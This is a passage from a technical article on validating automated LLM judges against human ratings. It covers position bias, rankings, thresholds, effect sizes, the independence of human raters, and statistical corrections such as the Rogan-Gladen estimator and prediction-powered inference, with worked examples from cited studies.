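A judge's rank also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, where people chose the answers they preferred, and 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels mark the objectively correct answer. The kappas on MT-Bench were so close that small differences moved judges several places.

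### Judges that repeat themselves

Repeating a judgment measures only reliability, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict each time. Norman and colleagues ran each comparison three to five times and measured how well the runs agreed. On a scale where 1 means identical verdicts, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. Both also had a strong position bias. Qwen favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons and Gemini in about 63%, even though each answer appeared equally often in both positions.

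How much a judge's bias toward the first answer distorts the result depends on the design. Suppose a judge chooses on merit in 80% of comparisons and picks the first answer regardless in the other 20%, and the warm reply should win 45% of the time on merit. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, the warm reply wins 46% of the time, so the direction is right but the gap is 8 points instead of 10. If the warm reply always comes first, it wins 56% of the time, and the direction reverses. The judge would give almost the same result if rerun under either design, so its consistency doesn't show that the result is correct.

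A judge's scores can be stable when repeated and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 responses three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively, with the average of nine people's scores, and were too high by 23.0 and 9.5 points.

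### Rankings that several judges share

*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 74 questions from the exams that Brazil uses to select magistrates. Four automated judges scored the answers from 0 to 10 using the official marking rubrics. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a Kendall's W of 0.984.

The four judges also nearly agreed on the largest difference, placing the best model 4.59 to 5.48 points ahead of the worst. But their estimates of the best model's lead over the second-best ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 points, a threefold difference. W is high in large part because the models' average scores were widely spread, from 1.82 to 6.97.

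To check the top of the scale, Pires and colleagues had a model write answers with access to the rubrics. All four judges gave these answers nearly full marks, which shows that the judges can recognise answers that follow the rubric closely. But Pires and colleagues caution that judges can agree on a score without it being correct, and they have not yet compared the scores with human examiners' scores.

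Judges can agree because they share an error. On all seven sets of ordered ratings that Rao and Callison-Burch examined, the five judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. When each judge's errors were averaged on each set, 31 of the 35 averages were on the severe side.

Even when a ranking is stable, it can be unclear what quality the judges ranked the models on. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with a baseline's. Four judges rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. A statistical model that predicted each verdict from the five ratings left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and up to 90.5% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning turned off.

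Some of that isn't error, because a judge might reasonably give correctness more weight for a maths question than for a poem, and the model used the same weights throughout. But if a verdict barely depends on the stated criteria, it can't be evidence of how well a response meets them.

The benchmark then turns the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which place all models on one scale according to their wins. At that stage the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues regard this as false stability, though part of it is legitimate because averaging over 500 prompts removes noise. The more serious problem is that most of the criteria ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.93. Better models may be better at everything, or the judges may have scored all five criteria from one general impression. Either way, the benchmark can't show that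 a model leads in correctness rather than in style.

### Validity belongs to a conclusion

A judge's scores can support one conclusion but not another, so it makes little sense to call the judge valid or invalid in general. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies a view from educational testing to machine learning. On this view, associated with Michael Kane, validity is a property of how people interpret or use a score. Evaluators first state the conclusion they want to draw and the assumptions it requires, then look for evidence for each assumption. The table applies this approach to five common uses of a judge's ratings.

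| Use | Harmless errors | Fatal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of an effect | Severity and compression that are equal in both conditions; random error, given enough replies | Error that favours one condition by more than the measured effect |
| Ranking | Severity and compression that are equal for all models | Bias toward particular models; noise larger than the gaps between neighbours |
| Passing a threshold | Errors that move nothing across the line | Severity or leniency near the line |
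| Size of an effect | Equal severity, for a raw difference | Compression, floors and ceilings; any error that depends on the condition |
| Comparison across studies | Errors that are identical in both studies | Any change in judge, scale, wording or prompt labels that shifts scores |

### Direction

A claim about direction does not need high agreement on individual items. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with one human vote. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with the votes only weakly, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30. Yet the voters significantly preferred one model in 23 pairs, and each of the two judges favored the same model as the voters in 22 of them. Much of the disagreement was noise in both the votes and the judges' verdicts, and it averaged out.

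GPT-6 Luna, which ran with reasoning turned off, had a kappa of 0.05. It reached a significant conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and matched the voters on seven. On 16 pairs, it failed to reach the voters' direction even with as many as 100 verdicts.

Without the votes, a second judge would have helped only a little. Requiring Luna and Haiku to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes, but gave a conclusion for only eight pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, and both were wrong on one of them.

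To justify a claim about an effect's direction, a study needs the judge's signed error in each condition. If the two errors differ by clearly less than the measured effect, allowing for margins of error, the direction is reliable. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) ran this kind of check by having three people score a sample of the outputs a judge had scored, then comparing the average gap between judge and people on GPT models with the gap on Claude models. A single agreement figure for the whole sample would have hidden any bias toward either family.

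### Ranking

There is a strong case that rankings are enough for most purposes. Most evaluations are used to choose something, such as a model to buy, a version to release or a prompt to keep, and choosing requires only a ranking. Points on a flattery rubric have no natural unit, so even a precise, correct effect size would often be hard to use. A company that needs a model to meet a threshold can also use a ranking, by including a model it already considers acceptable and checking which candidates beat it.

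Rankings of models have also tended to be reliable. *Position* (2025) recounts that when researchers rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks, models' accuracy scores changed but their order did not. Even a crude judge can rank models well. In the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, rankings from a simple check for whether an answer contained the reference text had an average correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4's.

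But trivia answers are right or wrong, and the models in that study differed widely. *Position* adds that image-recognition rankings are stable only when all the models learned from the same data, a condition that competing chat models rarely meet. Rankings can be unreliable where taste matters more. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, judges' rankings typically correlated with those of human panels at 0.35 or less, and different judges often ranked the models differently.

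A judge's bias toward particular models does the most damage. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) point out in *JuStRank* that the usual way of validating judges, on individual answers, misses this bias because it ignores which model wrote each answer. In Han and Kim's data, voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine models, while two newer Claude judges placed it fourth. The five judges' rank correlations with the voters (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The voters are not necessarily right, since they may reward presentation over accuracy, but these judges can't all represent the preferences of the same public.

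A high correlation across many models also doesn't show that a judge can tell the best ones apart. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that adding more varied systems raises the correlation even if the judge can't do this. Buyers are usually choosing among the best systems, so evidence for a ranking should come from the systems they are considering, with a margin of error for the gap between each adjacent pair.

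Some choices also require knowing the size of an effect. If users prefer the warm prompt but it flatters them more, the two rankings are opposite, so they aren't enough to decide which prompt to ship.

### Passing a threshold

A judge's severity cancels out when models are compared, but it can decide whether a model passes. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 178 real requests from users of their company's scientific assistant. Three judges scored the results on a rubric where 8 out of 10 meant work that a scientist would accept with minor edits. The judges ranked the runs similarly, but their average scores differed by as much as a full point. Depending on the judge, between zero and two models reached 8. No person scored any of the runs, so nobody knows which ones a scientist would have accepted.

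With a pass mark of 6 in *Magis-Bench*, the judges GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 would each pass three models, but not the same three. Each would pass its own model and fail the other's. Either Gemini judge would pass both of those models and three more.

A limit on failures has to be adjusted for the judge's errors before it is applied to the judge's verdicts. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) calculates the adjusted cutoff by replacing the true rate with the limit in the earlier formula for yes/no verdicts. Suppose a company allows 5% bad replies, and its judge catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. The cutoff is then 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 14%. If the company applied the 5% limit directly to the judge's verdicts, it would reject even a perfect model, because the judge would flag 10% of its replies. *Noisy but Valid* also adjusts the cutoff for uncertainty in the judge's error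 rates, which are estimated from a small set of replies with known answers. Anyone making a threshold claim needs to measure these error rates, or the judge's signed error near the threshold, on replies like those the model will produce.

### Size of an effect

Evidence that establishes the direction of an effect may not establish its size. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) tested whether a language model could make code recovered from compiled programs easier to read. One person and an automated judge rated 20 pairs of raw and refined code. Both preferred the refined version in at least 18 pairs, and their ratings of overall usefulness had a rank correlation of 0.77. But the gap between the judge's ratings of raw and refined code was 2.8 times as large as the person's.

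The two raters disagreed almost entirely about the raw code, which was the control condition. The mean signed error for the refined code would have looked fine. With one human rater and 20 pairs, the study can't show which rater was closer to the truth, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. But it clearly shows that a respectable correlation can hide a nearly threefold difference in effect size.

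How a judge gives its ratings can also change the size of the scores without changing their order. When Feuer and colleagues had a judge rate the five criteria one at a time instead of together, the raw scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

To justify a claim about the size of an effect, evaluators need human ratings in both conditions so they can compare the judge's effect directly with the human one. They also need to check that scores don't cluster at either end of the scale. A slope relating judge scores to human ratings is weaker evidence if it was estimated on other texts, because the same judge can understate or exaggerate differences depending on the kind of writing.

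### Comparison across studies

When two studies use different judges, even a difference in severity distorts comparisons of their average scores. The essay judges whose averages spread over 219 points would make identical essays look like the work of very different writers. Raw effects and standardized differences avoid that problem, but slope still distorts raw effects, and noise still distorts standardized differences.

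Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether upgrading a judge has a predictable effect by comparing four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of human-labelled judgments. Only the step from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter version to its 4-billion version brought a reliable gain, and only on two of the four sets. The newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers reversed the order of the answers. If a system's score changes after such an upgrade, accuracy figures alone can't show whether the new judge is better or just biased differently.

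Software can also shift results. In one experiment, pairs of judges debated before giving a final verdict, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But the program recorded "A" whenever it failed to read a judge's first verdict, and it kept no count of these failures. Yang, Hou and Yang therefore do not attribute the gain to the debate, and recommend that evaluators publish the raw outputs and failure counts.

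The best evidence for comparing effects across studies is a shared set of replies from both conditions, which each study's judge scores along with the study's own replies. If the two judges' scores show the same effect on the shared set, the studies' other effects are more likely to be comparable. If the effects differ, the difference shows roughly how far apart the judges are, though it may not carry over to other kinds of replies. Without a shared set, readers can often compare the direction of two studies' effects but not their size.

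## What independent human ratings add

Having two judges score the same replies can show that they measure different effects, but not which effect is closer to the truth. Evaluators usually use human ratings to decide that. These ratings are an independent check only if neither the judge's scores nor the evaluators' hopes influenced them.

### What makes human ratings independent

Raters should not see the judge's scores. People who see a number tend to move towards it, an effect called anchoring, which Kapetanovic and colleagues also found in automated judges. Suppose raters who haven't seen the judge's scores would report a gap of 1 point between warm and control replies, and the judge reports 3. If they see the scores and move halfway towards them, they will report 2. The judge's gap will then appear to be 1.5 times the human gap instead of three times.

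Raters should also not know which condition an output came from, because their expectations can raise the scores in one condition only, and that error does not cancel when the conditions are compared. In the main experiment of *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people worked with a chat model after reading a page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present, although the description had no detectable effect on the quality of people's work. These people rated a model they had used, so the effect on someone who reads a single reply may be smaller or larger.

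Raters can sometimes recognise the condition even without labels, because a warm reply still sounds warm, so they should not know the hypothesis either. Someone who recognises the warm replies but does not know that the staff expect more flattery in them has less reason to score in the expected direction. The same study had members of the research group rate some of the finished work to check its judge. They did not know the model, the condition or the judge's scores, but they knew the project's general aims.

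Human raters and the judge must use the same rubric, or differences in wording will look like differences between raters. But if the staff keep rewriting the rubric until people reproduce the judge's scores, the agreement shows only that they fitted the rubric to those scores. They should base the rubric on a definition of flattery and finalize it before anyone compares scores.

People should rate outputs from every condition, because the judge's error in estimating an effect is the difference between its errors in the two conditions being compared. Within each condition, researchers should pick outputs at random or correct for how they picked them. If they check only the outputs that the judge scored highest, the judge will look more lenient than it is, because those outputs include the ones it happened to overrate.

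### One volunteer and twenty pairs of programs

A decompiler turns a program's processor instructions back into code, but the original names and comments are usually gone, and functions end up with names like FUN_00101169. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Claude Sonnet 5 refined such code by adding descriptive names, types and comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the raw and refined versions, presented in random order, from 1 to 5 on four criteria. A volunteer who did not know the hypotheses and had no experience with this kind of code rated 20 pairs on the same criteria.

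| | Volunteer: raw | Volunteer: refined | Gap | Judge: raw | Judge: refined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | 2.05 | 4.60 | 2.55 | 1.10 | 4.65 | 3.55 |
| Structure | 3.65 | 4.25 | 0.60 | 3.15 | 4.50 | 1.35 |
| Comments | 1.45 | 4.90 | 3.45 | 1.00 | 4.85 | 3.85 |
| Overall usefulness | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The judge's gap between raw and refined code was larger than the volunteer's on every criterion, from 12% larger for comments to nearly three times as large for overall usefulness. On usefulness, the judge scored the raw code 1.70 points lower than the volunteer did and the refined code 0.50 points higher. The raw code therefore accounts for about three quarters of the disagreement on usefulness, less than the paper's "almost entirely" suggests, and nearly all of it on naming and comments.

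One possible reason is that the volunteer and the judge agreed fairly well about what the code looked like but weighed its faults differently. The volunteer gave the raw code 3.00 for usefulness, between the volunteer's scores for structure and naming. The judge gave it 1.30, close to the judge's own scores for naming and comments, as if code without good names and comments were hardly useful.

The correlation of 0.77 for usefulness does not show this. It covers all 40 versions, raw and refined together, so it mostly reflects both raters' ability to tell the two kinds apart. For structure, where the volunteer saw a gap of only 0.60, the correlation was 0.37.

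Twenty pairs are enough to show that this judge and this volunteer differ systematically. When the volunteer rated four pairs a second time, only 25% of the scores stayed the same and the average change was 0.94 points, so a disagreement about any single program is weak evidence of a real difference. But the judge reported the larger gap in 17 of the 20 pairs. If each rater had been equally likely to do so, the judge would have reported the larger gap in 17 or more pairs about once in 800 tries.

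One volunteer's ratings cannot show how other people would rate the pairs, even if the volunteer rated 200 of them. Ten people rating 20 pairs would show how much human ratings vary. Someone who reads decompiled code for a living might find the raw version more or less useful than the volunteer did. The comparison was also not part of the study's registered plan, and the paper recommends an experienced panel.

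The judge and the refining model come from the same developer, so family preference might have raised the scores for refined code. But it does not easily explain the judge's low scores for the raw code, which account for most of the disagreement.

### When people report the larger effect

People can also see a larger effect than the judge does. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) studied two ways of getting a model to explain things by analogy. One was to ask for an analogy in the prompt. The other was steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it answers a plain question. The control was the plain question without steering.

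A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judged how well each reply used an analogy, from 1 to 5. Fifteen paid raters, who did not know the conditions, then used the judge's rubric to score the replies for 30 concepts. The judge's row in the table shows the average of Xu's results for the same three models over 300 concepts, so the two rows cover different sets of replies and are only roughly comparable.

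| | Plain | Steered | Asked for an analogy | Effect of steering | Effect of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.32 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 1.84 | 2.48 |
| Judge | 2.73 | 3.34 | 4.07 | 0.61 | 1.34 |

Human raters and the judge ranked the three conditions in the same order, and their scores for individual replies had a rank correlation of 0.66. But the effect of steering was three times as large in the human ratings as in the judge's. Steering also had about three quarters of the effect of asking in the human ratings, compared with less than half in the judge's.

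As with the decompiled code, people and the judge disagreed most about the control. People scored the plain replies close to the minimum, while the judge gave them middling scores. The rubric's criterion is a clear, developed analogy, so the human scores seem to follow it more closely, although some plain replies may have contained analogies. A team could not have predicted from the two correlations, 0.77 and 0.66, that one judge's scores would show a larger effect than the human ratings and the other's a smaller one.

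### Agreement that depends on the task

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, people used chat models to recreate a picture, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 judged the results, and three people rated 54 submissions for each task. The judge's rank correlation with the average human rating ranged from 0.58 for pictures to 0.16 for acronyms.

The paper argues that the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another, since both correlations average 0.30, but this comparison favors the judge. The human figure compares one person's ratings with another's, while the judge's figure compares its ratings with the average of three people's, which contains less noise. If two people's ratings correlate at r, a fourth person's ratings should correlate with the average of three at about r × √(3 / (1 + 2r)).

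| Task | One person with another | Fourth person with the average of three (estimated) | Judge with the average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Job messages | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Acronyms | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

On pictures, where everyone could compare the result with a target, the judge agreed with human raters at least as well as another person would. On the two open-ended tasks, it did about half as well. With 54 submissions per task, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.25, so the shortfall on either task alone could be due to chance.

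In the same ratings, both the judge and people scored work done with GPT models higher than work done with Claude models. The judge's averages were 3.85 and 3.56, a lead of 0.29 points, while people's were 3.52 and 3.40, a lead of 0.12. The judge, GPT-5, may have favoured its own model family, but the difference between the two leads was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

### Single replies and model averages

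A judge can agree poorly with people about single replies but much better about models' average scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) had 151 paid raters and three judges score the same 300 replies from 25 models on five traits, such as how guarded or wordy they were. No judge scored models from its own provider. The correlation between people and judges ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness on single replies, and from 0.38 for deference to 0.78 for guardedness on the models' average scores.

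Averaging produces this pattern because it shrinks the error variance in the earlier formula for the correlation between two raters. For averages of n replies, that formula becomes

correlation = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance / n)

Suppose the error variance is four times the variance between models. The correlation is then 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20 for single replies and 1 / (1 + 4/12) = 0.75 for averages of 12 replies. Contreras had 12 replies per model on average.

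The actual correlations rose less than that. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.14 for single replies should become 0.66 for averages of 12, but for deference it reached only 0.38. Some of the agreement on single replies probably came from differences between prompts, since some prompts invite caution from every model. Some errors may also recur across a model's replies. If a judge reads one model's usual style as deferential and people do not, averaging more of that model's replies will not remove the error.

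Contreras picked the 300 replies to include low, medium and high judge scores, which tends to raise correlations. For guardedness, the correlation between model averages was 0.78 on those replies but 0.63 when the judges' averages came from all 2,500 replies in the study.

Human ratings also showed that the judges tied wordiness more closely to length than people did. The correlation between average wordiness ratings and the number of words in the models' replies was 0.87 for the judges and 0.44 for people. A treatment that made replies longer without adding needless disclaimers or preambles could therefore look much wordier to the judges than to people.

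Contreras also had the models fill in questionnaires about their own behaviour. Their self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant, and Contreras calls the result suggestive, but it is still a reason not to validate one automated measure against another.

### Different standards for the same quality

Reading the cases where people and a judge disagree most can show whether their ratings measure the same quality. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models explain in one sentence what a speaker meant in excerpts from interviews with maths teachers. Trained evaluators, who could read the whole transcript, rated 60 of these explanations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all of them on ready-made criteria from Amazon's evaluation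 service.

In one excerpt, an interviewer exclaimed, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot." A model explained that the interviewer was astonished. Human evaluators gave this explanation an average of 4.89 out of 5, while the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not said so. Another explanation claimed that a speaker had extensive experience, based on a few hesitant words about being a maths teacher. The judge gave it 5 and the evaluators gave it 2.22. The evaluators were rating whether the model had understood the speaker, while the judge was mostly rating whether the explanation stayed close to the speaker's words. If a new prompt made a model infer unstated meaning more often and more accurately, the evaluators might report an improvement and the judge a decline.

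Across the five models, the judge's average scores were 0.91 points higher than the human evaluators'. Much of that gap is leniency, which would cancel out in a comparison between models. But the gap ranged from 0.56 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.15 for Llama 4 Scout, and that variation would not cancel out. The judge gave 59 of the 60 explanations the top score for coherence, so that rating barely distinguished them. The judge and the evaluators also used different criteria, so the study cannot show how closely the judge would have followed the evaluators' rubric.

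### How far people can be trusted

Agreement among human raters varies widely between studies. The nine annotators in Tiwari's study scored short answers from a small model without seeing the judges' scores, and their ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Noise in the human ratings therefore can't explain why the judges' scores correlated poorly with them. A single rating from Han and colleagues' trained evaluators had a reliability of only about 0.5. In Contreras's study, even the average of the few ratings for each reply had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.43.

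More raters help at a predictable rate. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k raters has

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5, three raters reach 0.75, which matches what Han and colleagues found. With r = 0.2, it takes 12.

Adding human raters does less to correct severity and compression, because people show both too. Suppose one person scores everything a point lower than another. If the first rates only the warm replies and the second only the controls, they will understate the effect by a point. Having each person rate both conditions, as Xu's design did, removes this error. Compression is harder to detect. The staff can identify severe raters by comparing their averages, but they can't tell from the ratings alone whether the whole panel is avoiding the ends of the scale. They could test for this by adding a known number of unearned compliments to some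 replies.

Training can help human raters agree more closely, as with the two essay raters in Sunkavalli's audit, but it does not guarantee that they follow the rubric. They may still reward length, for example, as the human raters in Rangel and Davalos's data seemed to.

Whether the raters should be experts depends on the question. Paid members of the public suit questions about how a reply strikes the public, and they are cheap enough to recruit in large numbers. They are less suitable when a reply can be clear but wrong, because they may not notice the error.

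In the refined decompiled code, the names resembled the original programmers' names more than chance would predict. But scrambling the variable names in the input, so that nobody could follow which value went where, hardly changed this resemblance, and the judge's readability scores stayed near the top. The model may have supplied names it usually produces, or inferred them from the operations that remained. Someone who rates only readability would not notice a plausible name in the wrong place. An expert tracing the program might notice it, and comparing the code with the original source would show whether the name was wrong.

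### Questions with more than one defensible rating

Some disagreement remains even among careful experts, because the question has no single right answer. One reader may take "What a bold opening!" as flattery, another may take it as a neutral remark, and a third may find both readings reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate.

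Evaluators usually make each rater pick one answer, then treat the most common answer as correct. Guerdan and colleagues separate three things that this procedure mixes: real differences in how people read the item, lapses of attention, and how people choose when they would accept more than one answer. A judge may accept the same answers as people do, yet look inaccurate because it chooses differently when more than one is acceptable.

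This can also change an effect. In the invented example below, people and the judge agree completely on which replies are clear and which could be read either way.

| | Clearly flattering | Either reading | Clearly not flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm replies | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Control replies | 20% | 10% | 70% |

If people call three quarters of the doubtful replies flattering, they will find flattery in 60% of the warm replies and 27.5% of the controls, a gap of 32.5 points. If the judge calls only a quarter of them flattering, it will report 40% and 22.5%, a gap of 17.5 points. The gap would be 10 points if none of the doubtful replies counted and 40 if all of them did. Neither the people nor the judge would be mistaken, because the evidence does not favor any one figure between those two.

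Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. A "maybe" option serves the same purpose for a yes/no question, provided raters always use it when both answers seem defensible. In a test with five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the judge chosen by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for more than one reasonable answer. Their statistical model makes the simplifying assumption that all raters make errors at the same rate.

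### Whether people define the target

One view is that human judgement defines what an automated judge should measure. This is most convincing for qualities that are effects on people, such as being funny, warm or easy to understand. If a large, representative group of people does not find an acronym funny, a judge that gives it full marks is wrong, and no other fact could show it to be right. Contreras therefore treats human ratings as the main standard.

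The other view is that human ratings are one more measurement, with errors of their own. This is more convincing when the answer doesn't depend on opinion, such as whether a proof is valid, a program crashes or a dose is safe. If people and an automated judge disagree on such a question, at least one of them is wrong, and it may well be the people, particularly on problems that few of them can solve. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* takes this view even of ratings of usefulness, and treats neither the human volunteer nor the automated judge as validated.

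Even on the first view, a particular panel can be wrong. Ratings from ten distracted people who know which model is new may not match what the public would find funny. Persuasiveness is a harder case because people may misjudge what persuades them, so the number of employers who answer a job message is better evidence than anyone's rating of it. Whether a comment counts as toxic depends on whose reactions count and how many people must object. Guerdan and colleagues describe that cutoff as a policy decision, so collecting more ratings can't settle it.

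Judging flattery involves both kinds of question. Almost anyone can say how much praise a reply contains, but judging whether a short story deserves that praise takes someone who knows good writing. The staff could have ordinary users rate the praise in the replies and have editors rate the stories without seeing the replies. If an automated judge reports too large an effect, these separate ratings would show whether it is overrating the praise or underrating the stories.

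## Correcting automated ratings with a human sample

When people rate a small random sample of the replies, researchers can measure the automated judge's errors on that sample and use them to correct its results on the rest. They can also calculate an interval that accounts for the uncertainty of the correction.

### Correcting yes/no verdicts

The earlier formula for yes/no verdicts gave the rate a judge will report from the true rate, its sensitivity q1 and its specificity q0. Solving it for the true rate gives

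true rate = (observed rate + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose a judge with q1 = 0.7 and q0 = 0.8 flags 40% of the warm replies and 30% of the control replies as flattering:

warm replies: (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%

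control replies: (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.50 = 20%

The judge reported an effect of 10 points, and the corrected effect is 20.

The division also magnifies errors. Here the denominator is 0.5, so an error of 2 points in an observed rate becomes an error of 4 points in the corrected one. If q1 and q0 added up to 1.1, the same error would become 20 points. If they added up to exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero. The judge would then flag flattering and plain replies equally often, so its verdicts would contain no information.

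The staff also have to estimate q1 and q0 from the human sample. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q1 + q0 − 1)²

where p is the observed rate among n replies, θ is the corrected rate, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of human-rated replies that people called flattering and plain. Suppose the judge rates 1,000 replies per condition, and the human sample contains 100 flattering and 100 plain replies from each. The corrected effect is then 20 points, give or take 19.5. If people had rated 200 randomly chosen replies per condition and the staff had ignored the judge, the margin would have been 8.8 points.

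Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and 200 human labels. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended. Intervals based on raw verdicts almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

But the corrected estimate can have a wider interval than an estimate from the human labels alone. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both before the correction can give a narrower interval than the human labels alone, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. At 90% on both, the interval is narrower only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini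 was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

### Correcting scores

For scores, the standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. It subtracts the judge's average error:

corrected average = judge's average on all replies − average of (judge's score − human score) on the human-rated replies

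The original version leaves the human-rated replies out of the first average, which makes little difference when there are few of them. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation and call it the "difference estimator".

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that an inaccurate judge makes the method's result less precise but not invalid. The method does require that the human-rated replies be a random sample of the replies under study, and that the judge be fixed before anyone uses those ratings. If the staff rewrite the judge's prompt until its scores match 100 human ratings, its errors on those 100 replies will be smaller than its errors elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. They need fresh human ratings for the correction. The method also treats the human ratings as the truth, so its interval does not account for any error that the whole panel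 shares.

### A separate correction for each condition

A correction can fix both averages and still leave the effect wrong. In an invented example, the judge overrates flattery by 1.2 points in warm replies and by 0.2 in control replies.

| | Warm replies | Control replies | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Judge minus people, on the human sample | +1.2 | +0.2 | |
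| Corrected separately | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Corrected by the pooled error, +0.7 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

If researchers pool human ratings from both conditions to estimate a single correction, they subtract the same number from both averages. The difference between the averages stays the same, no matter how many ratings they collect. To correct the effect, they need human ratings from each condition and a separate correction for each.

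The formula for yes/no verdicts has a similar trap. If the staff use the same q1 and q0 for both conditions, the corrected effect is

(observed rate for warm replies − observed rate for control replies) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

A shared correction undoes compression when the error rates are equal across conditions. But for any judge better than chance, it cannot change the sign of the effect. If differential error has reversed the effect, the correction makes the reversed effect larger.

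*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with two models' answers to multiple-choice biology questions. Judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key replaced human ratings. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on the test questions. But Mistral Large, one of the judges, rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's.

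| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates from Qwen's answers, used for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw estimate had the wrong sign, and the shared correction more than doubled its error, from 17.5 points to 37.8. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful, because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers (q1 + q0 = 1.09). Only the tuned method, described below, gave an estimate with the right sign, and it needed no more labels than the shared correction. Its interval still missed the true value. The most likely reason is that, with such a weak judge, the method relied heavily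 on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma seems to have had a larger lead.

Passing a test for equal error rates is not enough to justify using the same rates for both models. On maths questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 0.3 points higher than the other model's. Mistral Large's q1 + q0 differed by 0.12 between the two models, and the interval for that difference included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. By Fiedler's formula, the mismatch in error rates alone would shift Gemma's corrected accuracy by about 5 points.

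### Design-based supervised learning

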